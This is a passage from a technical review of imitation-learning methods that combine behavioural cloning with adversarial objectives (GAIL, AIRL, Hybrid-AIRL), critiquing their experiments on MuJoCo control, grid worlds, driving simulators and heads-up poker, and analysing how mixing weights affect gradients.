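$$\alpha_t = \alpha_0^{\,t},\qquad \alpha_0 = 0.5^{1/H},$$

where $H$ is the half-life. They use $H = 10$ on all the control tasks, which makes $\alpha_0$ about 0.933. Cloning's share is 50% after 10 iterations, 25% after 20, 3% after 50 and 0.1% after 100, so the later part of training is GAIL in all but name. They arrived at the half-life by running cloning alone and halving the number of passes through the data that it took to converge. This is a fixed schedule, unlike the adaptive weights of some later methods.

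*Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning* (2019) had already described annealing a cloning loss alongside an ordinary RL update, so that the learner could eventually outperform its demonstrator. Jena and colleagues worried instead that cloning would overfit when demonstrations were few. To test this, they gave the learner a single demonstration and compared the annealed weight with several fixed ones. Higher fixed weights sped up early learning but lowered the final score. The annealed version also learned fast and had the highest final score, most visibly on the Ant and Walker tasks.

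A permanent cloning term should do the most harm when there is only one demonstration, because it keeps pulling the policy towards the quirks of that recording. The sweep therefore supports annealing when data is scarce, but it doesn't show that a fixed weight does any harm when data is plentiful.

### Five robots, three seeds

The main experiments use five tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Four involve locomotion, and in the fifth, Reacher, an arm has to reach a target. Jena and colleagues trained each method with three random seeds and scored each policy on 20 runs. "Cloning, then GAIL" in the table is a supervised *warm-up*, in which cloning finishes before adversarial training begins.

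| | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Reacher | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 2967 ± 1224 | −389 ± 1166 | 1776 ± 859 | −86.7 ± 11.3 | 789 ± 579 |
| GAIL | 2733 ± 1108 | 4547 ± 117 | 3036 ± 721 | −9.8 ± 2.3 | 6718 ± 935 |
| Cloning, then GAIL | 1238 ± 725 | 3808 ± 1299 | 14 ± 30 | −9.8 ± 3.0 | 712 ± 542 |
| Annealed hybrid | 3942 ± 945 | 4558 ± 90 | 3554 ± 166 | −8.0 ± 2.7 | 6800 ± 388 |
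| Random actions | −327 ± 790 | −923 ± 97 | 15 ± 31 | −136.7 ± 24.0 | −3 ± 4 |
| Expert | 4067 ± 696 | 4501 ± 119 | 3593 ± 20 | −3.9 ± 1.8 | 6513 ± 1117 |

The hybrid has a higher average score than both pure methods on every task, but most of its margins over GAIL are small. The two are effectively tied on HalfCheetah, where the hybrid leads by 11 points and scores vary by about 100, and on Walker2d, where it leads by 82 and both methods already outperform the expert. They are also roughly tied on Reacher.

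The hybrid's clearest gain is on Ant, where it reaches 97% of the expert's score, against 73% for cloning and 67% for GAIL. But even this result comes from only three seeds. If the ± figures are standard deviations and most of the variation is between seeds, the lead of 1,209 points over GAIL is only about 1.4 standard errors. Some of that lead may also come from the hybrid learning faster, if GAIL was still improving on Ant when training stopped. On Hopper, the hybrid beats GAIL by about 500 points, and its scores vary much less.

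The hybrid improves much faster than GAIL, and this advantage is more consistent than its advantage in final score. The theory predicts faster learning with about the same final score when the discriminator and the policy network are good enough.

The cloning scores look low. Ho and Ermon found that cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on Reacher, yet here it does far worse. Cloning also had only 70% of the demonstrations to train on. GAIL is therefore the more meaningful comparison for the control tasks.

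### Grid worlds and a racing car

In the grid worlds, a learner has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in the next room, and every object's position changes each episode. Jena and colleagues used grids 8, 10 and 12 cells wide, with 200, 350 and 500 demonstrations from a path-finding program. Cloning did poorly, especially on larger grids, because short demonstrations leave most arrangements unseen. The hybrid ended at the same level as GAIL but reached it much sooner. They also ran plain RL on the true reward, which is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. On the largest grid, it had reached about 70% of the performance of GAIL and the hybrid after 30 million steps.

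In Car Racing, the learner steers from images of the track, and cloning alone beats GAIL alone, the reverse of the earlier result. With 20 demonstrations, cloning scored 695, GAIL 420 and the hybrid 733, against 740 for the expert. Jena and colleagues suggest that GAIL struggles because it has to learn to interpret images from a noisy reward, while most of the driving requires no planning. They estimate that the hybrid needs at least ten times less practice than GAIL. However, the hybrid's 37-point lead over cloning is smaller than the 98-point variation in cloning's scores.

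In an independent experiment on the same game, reported in *SQIL*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019) also found that cloning did well. It scored 698, close to the expert's 704, while a version of GAIL scored −66. They then turned the car sideways at the start, a position absent from the demonstrations. Cloning fell to −45, because the car tended to drive straight into the grass. SQIL, their own method, which gives a reward of 1 for demonstrated steps and 0 for the learner's own, scored 375 from the same position. Jena and colleagues did not include such a start in their racing test. It would have been a better test of what the adversarial term adds to cloning, because cloning leaves almost no room for improvement on the ordinary track.

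### Why cloning first and GAIL second fails

Running cloning first and then GAIL mostly failed in Jena and colleagues' control tasks, although Ho and Ermon had suggested it and a supervised warm-up does help in language-model distillation. On Hopper, cloning alone scored 1776, while cloning followed by GAIL scored 14, the same as random actions. In the grid worlds, performance dropped to zero after the cloning stage and never recovered. In Car Racing, the sequence scored 595, which was better than GAIL alone but worse than cloning alone. It matched GAIL only on Reacher.

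Jena and colleagues blame the warm start itself. Other researchers had found that a network trained first on part of a dataset and then on all of it can generalise worse than one trained on all of it from the start, and the cloned policy in this case had seen only 70% of the demonstrations. This might explain a final score somewhat below GAIL's, but it seems much too weak to explain why a hopping robot lost the ability to hop.

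Orsini and colleagues also saw cloned policies deteriorate quickly, which they attribute to the first updates using a critic and a discriminator with random weights. In their experiments, the warm-up had a very small overall benefit in most environments, while Jena and colleagues' results suggest a worse outcome. How much the policy deteriorates probably depends on the implementation.

Yue, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *OLLIE*, attribute the early drop to the discriminator alone. To test this, they ran each pretrained policy for more than 100 episodes and trained the discriminator thoroughly on the results before starting GAIL, and the drop disappeared. Because collecting those episodes requires extensive interaction with the environment, their own method instead derives a matching discriminator from quantities already computed during offline training.

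But that can't be the full explanation, because Jena and colleagues also trained the discriminator, on expert and cloned behaviour, before starting GAIL, and their policy still collapsed. The critic may be the cause. In their set-up, the policy and the value function share two hidden layers and differ only in their output layers. Cloning trains the policy's output layer but not the critic's. When GAIL starts, the critic's large errors produce misleading advantages, and correcting those errors also changes the shared layers on which the policy depends. Yue and colleagues' result suggests that an untrained critic does not always cause collapse, so the sharing may matter more. Warming up the critic as well, or giving it its own network, would test this guess. The collapse could also come from a discriminator that is too good. If it gives every learner action a value near 0, the reward $-\log(1-D)$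 is near zero everywhere and provides little information about how to improve.

The newest account is a theorem. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, bound the gap between expert and learner after $K$ rounds that begin from a cloned policy $\pi_1$ and an arbitrary reward $r_1$. Cloning shrinks one term of the bound, the initial distance between the two policies. It leaves another, which they call the reward error:

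$$\frac{1}{K}\Big[\big(J_{r^*}(\pi_E)-J_{r^*}(\pi_1)\big)-\big(J_{r_1}(\pi_E)-J_{r_1}(\pi_1)\big)\Big].$$

The first difference is how far the clone falls short of the expert under the true reward $r^*$, and the second is how far it falls short under the initial reward. If the clone scores 20 points below the expert under $r^*$ and they score equally under a random initial reward, the reward error is $20/K$.

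Xu and colleagues' remedy is to start with the reward $\log\pi_1(a\mid s)$, the clone's log-probabilities. If the clone is accurate, this is close to the true reward plus a shaping term, which doesn't affect differences in return between policies. This requires no extra training, because the cloned network provides both the initial policy and the initial reward. On eight simulated control tasks, they found that warming up the policy alone was about as slow as no warm-up and unstable on two tasks. Warming up both the policy and the reward was faster and steadier, particularly on two Walker tasks.

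The experiment explains the collapse more convincingly than the theorem does. If the clone behaves exactly like the expert, both differences are zero, so the reward error is also zero, whatever the initial reward. The term is large only when the clone is already poor, and it shrinks as training continues, but the grid-world policies never recovered. The analysis also assumes that the algorithm computes the value of every action exactly, which leaves out the critic's errors.

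The annealed hybrid avoids the problem under any of these explanations, except perhaps an overconfident discriminator. It doesn't start from a finished clone, and the cloning term stabilises the policy while the critic and discriminator learn from its rollouts. By the time cloning's share has fallen to 3%, both have had 50 rounds of training. We therefore can't tell from the hybrid's success which explanation is right.

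### A discriminator that never learns

Jena and colleagues also ran the hybrid with an untrained discriminator, so the reward came from its random initial weights. They kept the mixing weight at 0.5, because annealing would have left the policy to learn from this meaningless reward alone. The learner still improved faster than GAIL, and its final performance was better than cloning's.

The reward was random, so the improvement over cloning can't have come from a learned reward. Jena and colleagues think it came from practice in states outside the demonstrations. The random reward favours no action consistently there, so the learner comes to act more randomly. A cloned network never trains in those states and may be confidently wrong in them.

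The result could also have more mundane explanations. The untrained hybrid had all the demonstrations, while cloning had only 70% of them. Cloning scored −389 on HalfCheetah, so almost any improvement in training would show up as a gain there. Cloning on the full dataset for the same number of updates would have been a fairer comparison.

The random reward also carries more information than it appears to. As in the one-state example, $-\log(1-D)$ rewards the learner for prolonging an episode, which *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) describes as a survival bonus. Hopper, Walker2d and Ant end an episode when the robot falls. With $D$ near ½, a run of 1,000 steps collects about ten times as much reward as a fall after 100, and the critic can learn to assign a low value to leaning over. Orsini and colleagues found that this reward did much better than the alternatives on tasks of this kind,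 but that the advantage disappeared when they removed the bias.

Jena and colleagues checked for the effect by running GAIL alone with an untrained discriminator. This raised the task score only on Hopper, so a bonus for staying upright doesn't alone teach a robot to walk. The check doesn't rule out that the bonus helps a robot that is learning to walk from the cloning term. HalfCheetah doesn't have this problem because its episodes all have the same length.

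Reddy and colleagues provide better evidence that practice itself matters, using a game in which the learner lands a spacecraft. SQIL landed 89% of the time from an unfamiliar starting position, compared with 12% for a version without practice data and 41% for a version that used practice data but ignored what follows each action. From familiar positions, all three versions landed between 84% and 88% of the time. Because SQIL's rewards do separate the expert's steps from the learner's, these results support the general idea that a simple reward plus practice can work well, but not the stronger claim that a random reward is enough.

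The experiment suggests that much of the hybrid's early speed comes from cloning and that part of its gain over cloning requires no knowledge of the expert's reward. Jena and colleagues did not examine whether the hybrid also learns a better reward. Testing this would require freezing the discriminator and training a new policy on its output.

### Later tests in driving simulators

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving on Urban Environments*, Couto and Antonelo (2021) reused the annealed loss in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator. Their learner receives images from three cameras and follows a fixed route, with ten demonstrations from a program that steers along closely spaced points. On a 100-metre route with one turn, cloning averaged 78.3 out of 80, and GAIL and the hybrid both reached 80. On a 2.5-kilometre route with four turns, cloning scored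 about 174 out of 760. GAIL and the hybrid both reached 760 at their best, the hybrid much earlier. As in the grid worlds, the hybrid trained faster than GAIL but did not reach a higher score, although this result rests on three training runs for the short route and two for the long one.

Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues (2022), at the self-driving company Waymo, ran a much larger test in *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving*, training on ten-second segments from over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Their simulator is differentiable, so the program can calculate how a small change in steering would alter the discriminator's later output instead of estimating this by trial and error. They gave the adversarial policy loss twice the weight of the cloning loss, a mixing weight of one third, and kept this fixed throughout training rather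 than annealing it.

A segment counts as a success if the car follows its route without a collision and without leaving the road. The last two columns below use the same 18,593 segments, in which more than one route was possible:

| Success rate (%) | All test segments | Expert's route | New route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 94.18 | 92.22 | 80.34 |
| Adversarial | 97.45 | 95.91 | 88.11 |
| Both losses | 98.22 | 97.05 | 89.65 |
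| Recorded expert | 98.62 | 95.73 | – |

Across all 82,198 test segments, adding the cloning loss reduced the adversarial policy's failures by about 30%. The margins of error are around 0.1 percentage points, so the choice of test segments doesn't explain the difference, although those margins don't cover variation between training runs. This is stronger evidence for a hybrid than any single result in Jena and colleagues' table, and it concerns final performance rather than learning speed.

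The cloning loss removed 13% of failures on new routes, compared with 28% when the car followed the expert's route through the same segments. Most of the improvement on new routes came from driving off the road less often, and the differences in collisions and missed routes were within the margin of error. The smaller benefit on new routes makes sense if cloning mainly teaches what the expert did in situations like the recorded ones.

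Bronstein and colleagues also varied the relative weight of the two losses. Results were best when the adversarial loss had more weight than the cloning loss, and the best adversarial share was higher for new routes than for the expert's routes. So a permanent cloning term helped a learner with millions of recorded segments, although it had hurt one with a single demonstration. Even with that much data, the best cloning weight depended on how far the test departed from the recordings.

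## Supervising both the policy and the reward: Hybrid-AIRL in poker

Jena and colleagues left open whether a cloning loss also improves the learned reward. Silue and colleagues tested this in a November 2025 paper, revised in April 2026. Their method, Hybrid-AIRL, adds one supervised loss to AIRL's policy and another to its reward. After training, they freeze the reward and use it to train a new agent that never sees the demonstrations.

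The hardest task in the Hybrid-AIRL experiments is heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Each player has two private cards, and the dealer turns up five shared cards in stages, with a round of betting at each stage. Players win or lose money only at the end of a hand, so an agent that learns from its winnings gets a single number, which depends heavily on luck, for a whole series of decisions. A reward learned from experts could score each decision as the agent makes it.

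### Two losses and two weights

The policy minimises

$$L_{\text{policy}} = (1-\alpha)\big[-f(s,a) + \log\pi(a\mid s)\big] + \alpha\,L_{\text{BC}}.$$

The bracketed term is AIRL's objective with the sign reversed, and $f$ is the learned reward. $L_{\text{BC}}$ is the usual cloning loss for discrete actions, and for continuous ones it can be the squared difference between the learner's action and the expert's. Silue and colleagues keep $\alpha$ constant, whereas Jena and colleagues let it decay.

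The discriminator has a second weight, $\beta$:

$$L_{\text{disc}} = (1-\beta)\,L_{\text{AIRL}} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[(f(s,a) - r(s,a))^2\big].$$

$L_{\text{AIRL}}$ is the ordinary loss for telling expert from learner, and $r$ is the true reward the expert received at each recorded step. The second term ties $f$ to the true reward. The adversarial loss alone does not, so without this term a policy might do well under $f$ and badly at the task. If the true rewards are unknown, $\beta$ is 0.

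The two terms in the discriminator's loss have different targets. Silue and colleagues use the version of AIRL whose reward depends on both state and action, so the adversarial term pulls $f$ towards the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, which reflect an action's later consequences. The supervised term's target is the recorded reward $r$, which covers only the current step.

The conflict appears in MountainCar, one of the test tasks, where an underpowered car has to reach a flag on a hill and every step has a reward of −1 whatever the car does. Suppose that in some state the expert chooses action A 80% of the time, because A usually gets the car to the flag sooner, and B 20% of the time. At AIRL's solution, $f$ is −0.22 for A and −1.61 for B. The true reward is −1 for both, so the squared error pulls A's value down and B's up. With the policy held at 80/20 and $\beta = 0.25$,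 $f$ settles at −0.67 for A and −1.26 for B. A new policy trained on these values, with AIRL's bonus for randomness, would choose A only 64% of the time.

Reward supervision could still help in MountainCar by fixing the level of the reward. If an imperfectly trained $f$ is positive in the valley, a new agent collects more reward by staying there than by finishing. Pulling $f$ towards −1 gives the agent a reason to reach the flag. But at $\beta = 1$ the best result is the true reward, which doesn't guide the agent towards the flag.

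### Keeping bad examples in front of the discriminator

Cloning quickly makes the learner behave like the expert, which leaves the discriminator with few examples of poor play. If neither the expert nor the learner takes an action, the classification loss doesn't train $f$ on that action, so the value of $f$ there depends on how the network extrapolates. This does little harm to the current policy, which never takes the action. But a new agent starts by trying many different actions, and may find one that the frozen reward scores far too highly.

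Silue and colleagues therefore add Gaussian noise to the learner's actions before the discriminator sees them. Within each batch, the standard deviation falls from a large $\sigma_{\text{start}}$ for the first action to a small $\sigma_{\text{end}}$ for the last. Every batch then ranges from badly distorted to almost unchanged actions, and the discriminator learns to score the distorted ones low.

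The noise also affects the reward for actions the expert does take. Suppose, in the 80/20 example with $\beta = 0$, that the noise swaps the learner's action for the other one a fifth of the time. A learner that matches the expert perfectly then appears to choose A 68% of the time. If the discriminator's formula still uses the policy's noise-free probabilities, the ideal $f$ becomes −0.06 for A and −2.08 for B, and a new policy trained on it would choose A 88% of the time. The noise here exaggerates the expert's preferences, whereas reward supervision in MountainCar weakened them. If the noise never falls to zero, some of this distortion would remain in the final reward.

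Adding noise to discrete actions carries another risk. If an action enters the discriminator as a vector such as (0, 1, 0), noise could turn it into (0.1, 0.9, −0.2), which no player can choose. The discriminator could then identify the learner's actions by their fractional values without learning anything about poker. Whether this happens depends on how the program encodes actions.

Noise also changes only the actions and leaves the states as they are. The discriminator sees bad actions in good states, but it still sees few of the bad states in which a new agent begins. *EvIL* (2024) proposes three other ways to make a learned reward usable for retraining:

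- Keep the behaviour of all past policies in a buffer, and train the discriminator on the whole history.
- Train several policies, each with its own discriminator, and average the rewards, so that one discriminator's wild guess about an unvisited state counts for less.
- Reset the policy at random during training, so that it explores again instead of settling too early.

A buffer alone might not help Hybrid-AIRL much, because its learner clones the expert from the start and so produces little bad behaviour to store. Resets would supply more, including bad states as well as bad actions.

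### Six control tasks

Silue and colleagues first compared Hybrid-AIRL with AIRL on six tasks from Gymnasium, a standard collection of test environments. Pendulum, Ant and HalfCheetah have continuous actions, while Acrobot, LunarLander and MountainCar have discrete ones. The experts were RL agents trained on the true reward. Each method had ten training runs per task, compared with three in Jena and colleagues' experiments.

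During imitation, the hybrid's policy approached the expert's score faster than AIRL's and varied less between runs. But AIRL eventually learned an effective policy on these tasks, so the hybrid mostly made policy learning faster and more stable. Jena and colleagues had found much the same when they added cloning to GAIL.

In the second stage, the retraining test, Silue and colleagues froze each learned reward, trained a new agent on it with a standard RL algorithm and scored that agent on the true task. The hybrid's reward did at least as well as AIRL's on every task. Silue and colleagues report that on most tasks the new agents matched or approached agents trained directly on the true reward.

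The reward results are harder to interpret than the policy results because the hybrid may have received true rewards during training. Fu and colleagues hid these from AIRL to imitate settings where nobody has written down a reward. Wherever $\beta$ was above zero, the hybrid's gain may have come from the true rewards alone. Silue and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0 in poker, so the poker results don't have this problem.

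### A million recorded decisions and no folds

The poker demonstrations come from the IRC Poker dataset, a collection of online games by amateurs and professionals, including one world champion. It provides more than a million state-action pairs for heads-up limit hold'em. But when a player folds, giving up the hand and the money already bet, the cards stay hidden, so the training data includes calls (matching a bet), raises and checks (passing without betting), but no folds. The recorded hands are probably also better than average, because players tend to fold weak ones.

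Silue and colleagues measured how often the learned policy chose the same action as the expert. Hybrid-AIRL agreed more often than AIRL throughout training and varied less. In the conference version's chart, agreement in poker lies roughly between 30% and 60%.

Perfect agreement isn't possible when experts vary their play. If an expert chooses A 80% of the time and B 20%, a learner with the same probabilities agrees only 68% of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$). A learner that always chooses A agrees 80% of the time, although it is a worse copy and, in poker, easier to read. The measure also favours the hybrid because the cloning loss directly trains the policy to predict the expert's action, so a purely cloned policy might well have scored highest.

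Agreement with the expert can only be measured in states where the expert's action was recorded, so during training the learner may have chosen actions in recorded positions without playing the hands out. If so, the adversarial term lost its main theoretical advantage over cloning, which is that the learner practises in states it reaches by itself.

### Playing for big blinds

For the retraining test in poker, Silue and colleagues trained one new agent on the hybrid's frozen reward and another on AIRL's. Both used deep Q-learning (DQN), an RL method in which a network estimates the future reward of each action. Each agent then played against the default DQN agent from RLCard, an open-source library for card games, which had learned from the ordinary payoff at the end of each hand. The matches consisted of a million simulated tournaments over 20 random seeds.

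Poker researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand. Before play begins, one of the two players must bet the big blind and the other must bet a small blind of half the size. The players alternate between these roles.

| Reward used for training | Result against the default DQN agent |
|---|---|
| Hybrid-AIRL | +96 ± 14 |
| AIRL | −693 ± 34 |

The ± figures are standard errors. Silue and colleagues note that professionals consider a margin of 50 sizeable, so the hybrid's agent won by a wide margin, and the difference of 789 between the two learned rewards is very large.

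This is better evidence of an improved reward than anything in the earlier GAIL experiments, because the new agents learned only from the frozen rewards, with no cloning loss. With $\beta$ at 0, the hybrid's reward also did not use the true payoffs, so something in the hybrid's training must have made the reward more useful.

But both opponents were weak. A player who folds every hand loses 750 on this scale, because it gives up a full big blind in half the hands and half a big blind in the rest. The agent trained on AIRL's reward scored −693, which is barely better.

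The AIRL agent may even have been folding most of the time. At AIRL's solution, $f$ is the logarithm of a probability, so it can't be positive for a discrete action, and each further decision can only lower the agent's total reward. Folding avoids this by ending the hand. The demonstrations contain no folds, so if the learner never folded in training either, AIRL's network had no examples from which to learn a score for folding. In the hybrid, noise could have corrected this by giving the discriminator distorted actions that resembled folding, labelled as the learner's. This explanation is speculative, since other bad strategies can lose just as much, but counting how often each agent folded would test it.

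The default DQN agent was also no expert. Silue and colleagues point out that the agents trained against a random opponent, and that a player can profit against such an opponent by always raising. If the default agent learned this way too, its training did little to favour strategies that work against sensible play. A reward learned from good human players could give another agent an advantage over it even if the reward captured only the basics. Programs based on counterfactual regret minimisation, a method that gradually approaches an unbeatable strategy, have played poker at a superhuman level. A match against one would show how good the hybrid's agent is.

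If the 20 seeds changed the cards but not the trained agents, the standard errors reflect only the luck of the deal and omit the variation between training runs. The gap between the two rewards is probably too large for this to matter, but the +96 is less certain.

### The MountainCar maps

MountainCar has only two state variables, position and velocity, so Silue and colleagues could draw the learned rewards as maps. The colour at each point shows which of the three actions (thrust left, thrust right or no thrust) has the highest learned reward.

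The car can't climb the hill directly and has to build momentum by rocking back and forth. AIRL's map strongly favours thrusting right and never favours coasting. A new agent trained on this reward never learned to rock. The hybrid's map has a region for each action, and the agent trained on it reached the flag.

The bias towards the right seems to be the real fault in AIRL's reward. The missing no-thrust region needn't matter, because a car can solve the task without coasting if it always thrusts in the direction it is already moving. The expert presumably coasted in some states, and the hybrid reproduced that.

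The maps also give limited information about the expert's goal. Because the ideal $f$ only reflects how often the expert takes each action, a perfect map would just show the expert's most common action in every state, as would a map of a well-trained clone. The hybrid's map therefore shows that the reward describes the expert's strategy, but not that it captures the aim of reaching the flag. A reward of this kind could still favour rocking even if a stronger engine made it unnecessary. Silue and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards are not guaranteed to transfer to new dynamics.

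They report that AIRL's own policy eventually learned to solve the Gymnasium tasks, so in MountainCar a good policy seems to have come with a reward that couldn't train a new policy. This can happen because the policy learns from a sequence of rewards, each of which corrects its latest mistakes, and the frozen reward is only the last of them. In *f-IRL*, Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) describe the problem as a non-stationary reward and argue for methods that learn a single lasting one.

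### One setting at a time

Silue and colleagues varied the hybrid's four settings separately on MountainCar, with ten runs for each value:

| Setting | Works well | Effect of other values |
|---|---|---|
| Policy supervision, $\alpha$ | about 0.1 | 1.0 hurts |
| Reward supervision, $\beta$ | about 0.25 | 1.0 hurts |
| Initial noise, $\sigma_{\text{start}}$ | about 0.9 | – |
| Final noise, $\sigma_{\text{end}}$ | about 0.08 | reducing it to 0 is often worse |

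The Hybrid-AIRL paper attributes the failure at $\alpha = 1$ to the loss of the adversarial game, without which the discriminator can no longer learn a meaningful reward. This can't explain a poor policy, because at $\alpha = 1$ the policy loss is pure cloning and doesn't contain the reward, so if the policy did badly, the cause was cloning itself.

The explanation makes more sense for the reward, although the discriminator doesn't stop learning at $\alpha = 1$. It can still compare the clone with the expert, and in the one-state example the ideal $f$ was the same whatever the policy did. But the policy no longer searches for errors in the reward. An adversarial learner moves toward actions that the current $f$ overrates, and once it takes them, the discriminator lowers their value. A clone isn't trained on $f$, so it finds such errors only by accident.

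This would also explain why the policy and the reward might need different weights. Silue and colleagues note that the $\alpha$ that gives the best policy may not give the best reward for training a separate agent. More cloning makes the policy behave like the expert sooner but leaves less of the adversarial search that corrects the reward. They suggest choosing between fast learning and an accurate reward according to the application. They don't report the best $\alpha$ for each, so the size of this conflict is unknown, though it would disappear with unlimited data and perfect networks.

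A researcher who wants to reuse the reward can't choose $\alpha$ by watching the policy's score. They have to test each candidate value by training a second agent from scratch on the learned reward.

Carrying the values 0.1 and 0.25 over to other tasks would be unwise. MountainCar has two state variables, three actions and a true reward that is the same at every step, so it is an odd task for studying reward supervision. Silue and colleagues ran their sweeps only on MountainCar, though they say that noise helps especially in more complex environments.

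Another drawback of varying one setting at a time is that it can't show how the noise and $\alpha$ interact. The noise is meant to repair a side effect of cloning, so the best amount of noise should depend on $\alpha$.

### Comparisons that are missing

In poker, Hybrid-AIRL differs from AIRL in two ways, the cloning loss and the noise. Silue and colleagues introduced both together, so we can't tell which one was responsible for the 789-point difference. Training two more agents would settle this, one on the reward from AIRL with noise but no cloning, and the other on the reward from AIRL with cloning but no noise. If noise alone produced most of the difference, the result would be little evidence about combining supervised and adversarial objectives.

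Pure cloning is absent too, except as the $\alpha = 1$ setting in the MountainCar sweep. It would have been most useful as a baseline in poker. With over a million expert decisions to learn from, a cloned policy could have played the default DQN agent directly, without a learned reward or retraining, and might have beaten the hybrid's +96. The missing folds would have handicapped the clone, as they did the hybrid.

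The corresponding baseline for the reward would be the clone's log-probabilities, frozen and used to train a new agent. These estimate the same quantity as AIRL's $f$ and need no discriminator. If they did as well as the hybrid's reward in the retraining test, the adversarial half of the hybrid would be unnecessary in poker.

AIRL is a weak baseline in this kind of test, as Ni and colleagues had already found. Their own method, f-IRL, alternates between training a policy on the current reward and adjusting that reward so that the states the policy visits move closer to the expert's. They gave each method one demonstration, froze the reward it learned and trained new agents on that reward from scratch. On HalfCheetah, the new agent earned −3% of the expert's return with AIRL's reward, 102% with f-IRL's and 96% with the reward from maximum-entropy IRL, an older method. Neither f-IRL nor maximum-entropy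 IRL is a hybrid. On Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, AIRL's own policy did so badly that they did not retrain on its reward, while the other two methods produced agents with between 79% and 93% of the expert's return.

Those results may somewhat understate how well AIRL can perform. Ni and colleagues used their own implementation, with a reward that depended only on the state, and a much stronger expert. In Fu and colleagues' original HalfCheetah experiment, AIRL slightly outscored an expert that reached 1,811, whereas Ni and colleagues' expert scored 12,427. AIRL's performance evidently depends heavily on the implementation and the expert, so beating one version of it doesn't establish that supervision is the best remedy. Methods without a cloning loss have also produced rewards that survive retraining. Silue and colleagues leave comparisons with newer IRL methods to future work.

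They also call the lack of direct tests of the learned reward a key limitation of earlier IRL research. This is too strong, since Ni and colleagues ran such tests, and Fu and colleagues trained new policies on learned rewards in their maze and damaged-ant experiments. The head-to-head match is still a useful addition because it exposed a failure that a score against a random opponent could have hidden.

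### Was it the first hybrid?

Silue and colleagues claim to be the first to integrate a supervised loss into an IRL framework. Taken literally, this is wrong, because Klein, Geist and colleagues had already learned a reward by training a classifier to predict the expert's actions, without solving an RL problem, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification* (2012). *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which Silue and colleagues cite, describes this method and others that use regression.

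Jena and colleagues published the same weighted sum of a cloning loss and an adversarial policy loss five years earlier, which contradicts even the narrower reading that Silue and colleagues were the first to add a supervised loss to an *adversarial* method. Silue and colleagues don't cite that work. They could distinguish it from their own because it used GAIL, which they don't count as strictly IRL since it doesn't recover an explicit reward. That distinction is reasonable, but it concerns the discriminator, and the cloning term acts on the policy in the same way in both methods.

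Hybrid-AIRL seems to be new in combining a cloning loss on AIRL's policy, an optional true-reward loss on its discriminator, and noise that keeps giving the discriminator bad examples. In poker, the true-reward loss was switched off, so the training objective differs from the earlier hybrid's mainly in adding noise, keeping the mixing weight constant instead of decaying it, and using AIRL instead of GAIL.

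## Choosing and adapting the mixing weight

Hybrid-AIRL worked best on MountainCar with a cloning weight of about 0.1, and Waymo's driving policy used one third. This doesn't mean that the driving policy relied more on cloning. A weight multiplies a loss, but training moves the policy along the loss's *gradient*, which gives the direction and size of the change in each network parameter. The combined gradient is

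$$g = \alpha\,g_{\text{BC}} + (1-\alpha)\,g_{\text{adv}},$$

so the influence of cloning depends on how large $\alpha\,\|g_{\text{BC}}\|$ is compared with $(1-\alpha)\,\|g_{\text{adv}}\|$. If the two gradients are equally large, a weight of 0.1 gives cloning 10% of the total push. If the program then multiplies the reward by ten, cloning's share falls to about 1%, and it takes a weight of about 0.53 to bring it back to 10%.

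### One weight, three strengths

The one-state example, where the expert picks A 80% of the time, shows how far the share can move. Let $p$ be the learner's probability of A, and let the policy's only parameter be the log-odds of A. Cloning pushes the parameter up by $0.8 - p$. AIRL, with a perfect discriminator, pushes it up by $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the two actions' rewards.

Many RL programs also normalise advantages, which means dividing each batch of them by its standard deviation. The adversarial push then becomes $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, whatever the size of the reward. The table gives cloning's share of the total push when $\alpha$ is 0.1 throughout:

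| Learner's probability of A | Plain reward | Reward × 10 | Normalised advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.8% | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| 70% | 8.9% | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| 79% | 9.8% | 1.1% | 0.3% |

Normalisation removes the dependence on reward scale, but it makes cloning's share change during training. As the learner approaches the expert, the rewards for A and B become almost equal, and normalisation magnifies the small remaining difference. The cloning gradient still shrinks, so cloning's share falls more than twentyfold while $\alpha$ stays fixed, which amounts to an unintended annealing schedule.

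Batch size also affects the balance between the two losses. If a program sums the cloning loss over 256 expert pairs but averages the adversarial loss, it effectively multiplies the cloning weight by 256. When it averages both, a larger batch still makes the adversarial gradient less noisy. Going from 64 samples to 4,096 cuts the noise by a factor of eight, so the cloning gradient stands out more in each update.

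The effect of a given weight also depends on the form of the cloning loss. For a policy that outputs a Gaussian with fixed standard deviation $\sigma$, the log loss is the squared error divided by $2\sigma^2$, plus a constant. With $\sigma = 0.1$, a weight on the log loss is 50 times as strong as the same weight on the squared error. Weights from two papers are comparable only if both papers also report the sizes of the cloning and adversarial gradients during training.

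### A reward from matching

Annealing deals with drift by a schedule fixed in advance. Haldar, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *Watch and Match*, instead adjust the weight according to how the learner is doing. Their method, Regularized Optimal Transport (ROT), trains robots from camera images. Its reward comes from a matching computation, with no trained discriminator:

1. The learner runs one episode. An encoder network turns each of its images, and each image in the demonstration, into a list of numbers.
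2. The program computes a cost $C_{t,t'}$, the distance between the learner's step $t$ and the expert's step $t'$.
3. It looks for the cheapest matching $\mu^*$ between the two runs, in which every step on either side carries the same total share.
4. The learner's reward at step $t$ is $-\sum_{t'} C_{t,t'}\,\mu^*_{t,t'}$.

Suppose both runs have two steps. The learner's first step is 0.1 from the expert's first and 0.9 from its second, and the learner's second step is 0.8 and 0.4 away. Matching the steps in order costs $(0.1+0.4)/2 = 0.25$, while matching them crosswise costs 0.85. The program chooses the first and pays rewards of −0.05 and −0.20. If the learner had stayed in its first position, one of its two steps would still have had to match the expert's second, for a total cost of 0.5. A learner therefore can't score well by lingering in one good place. (In practice the program uses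 an approximation, the Sinkhorn algorithm, which spreads the shares out a little.)

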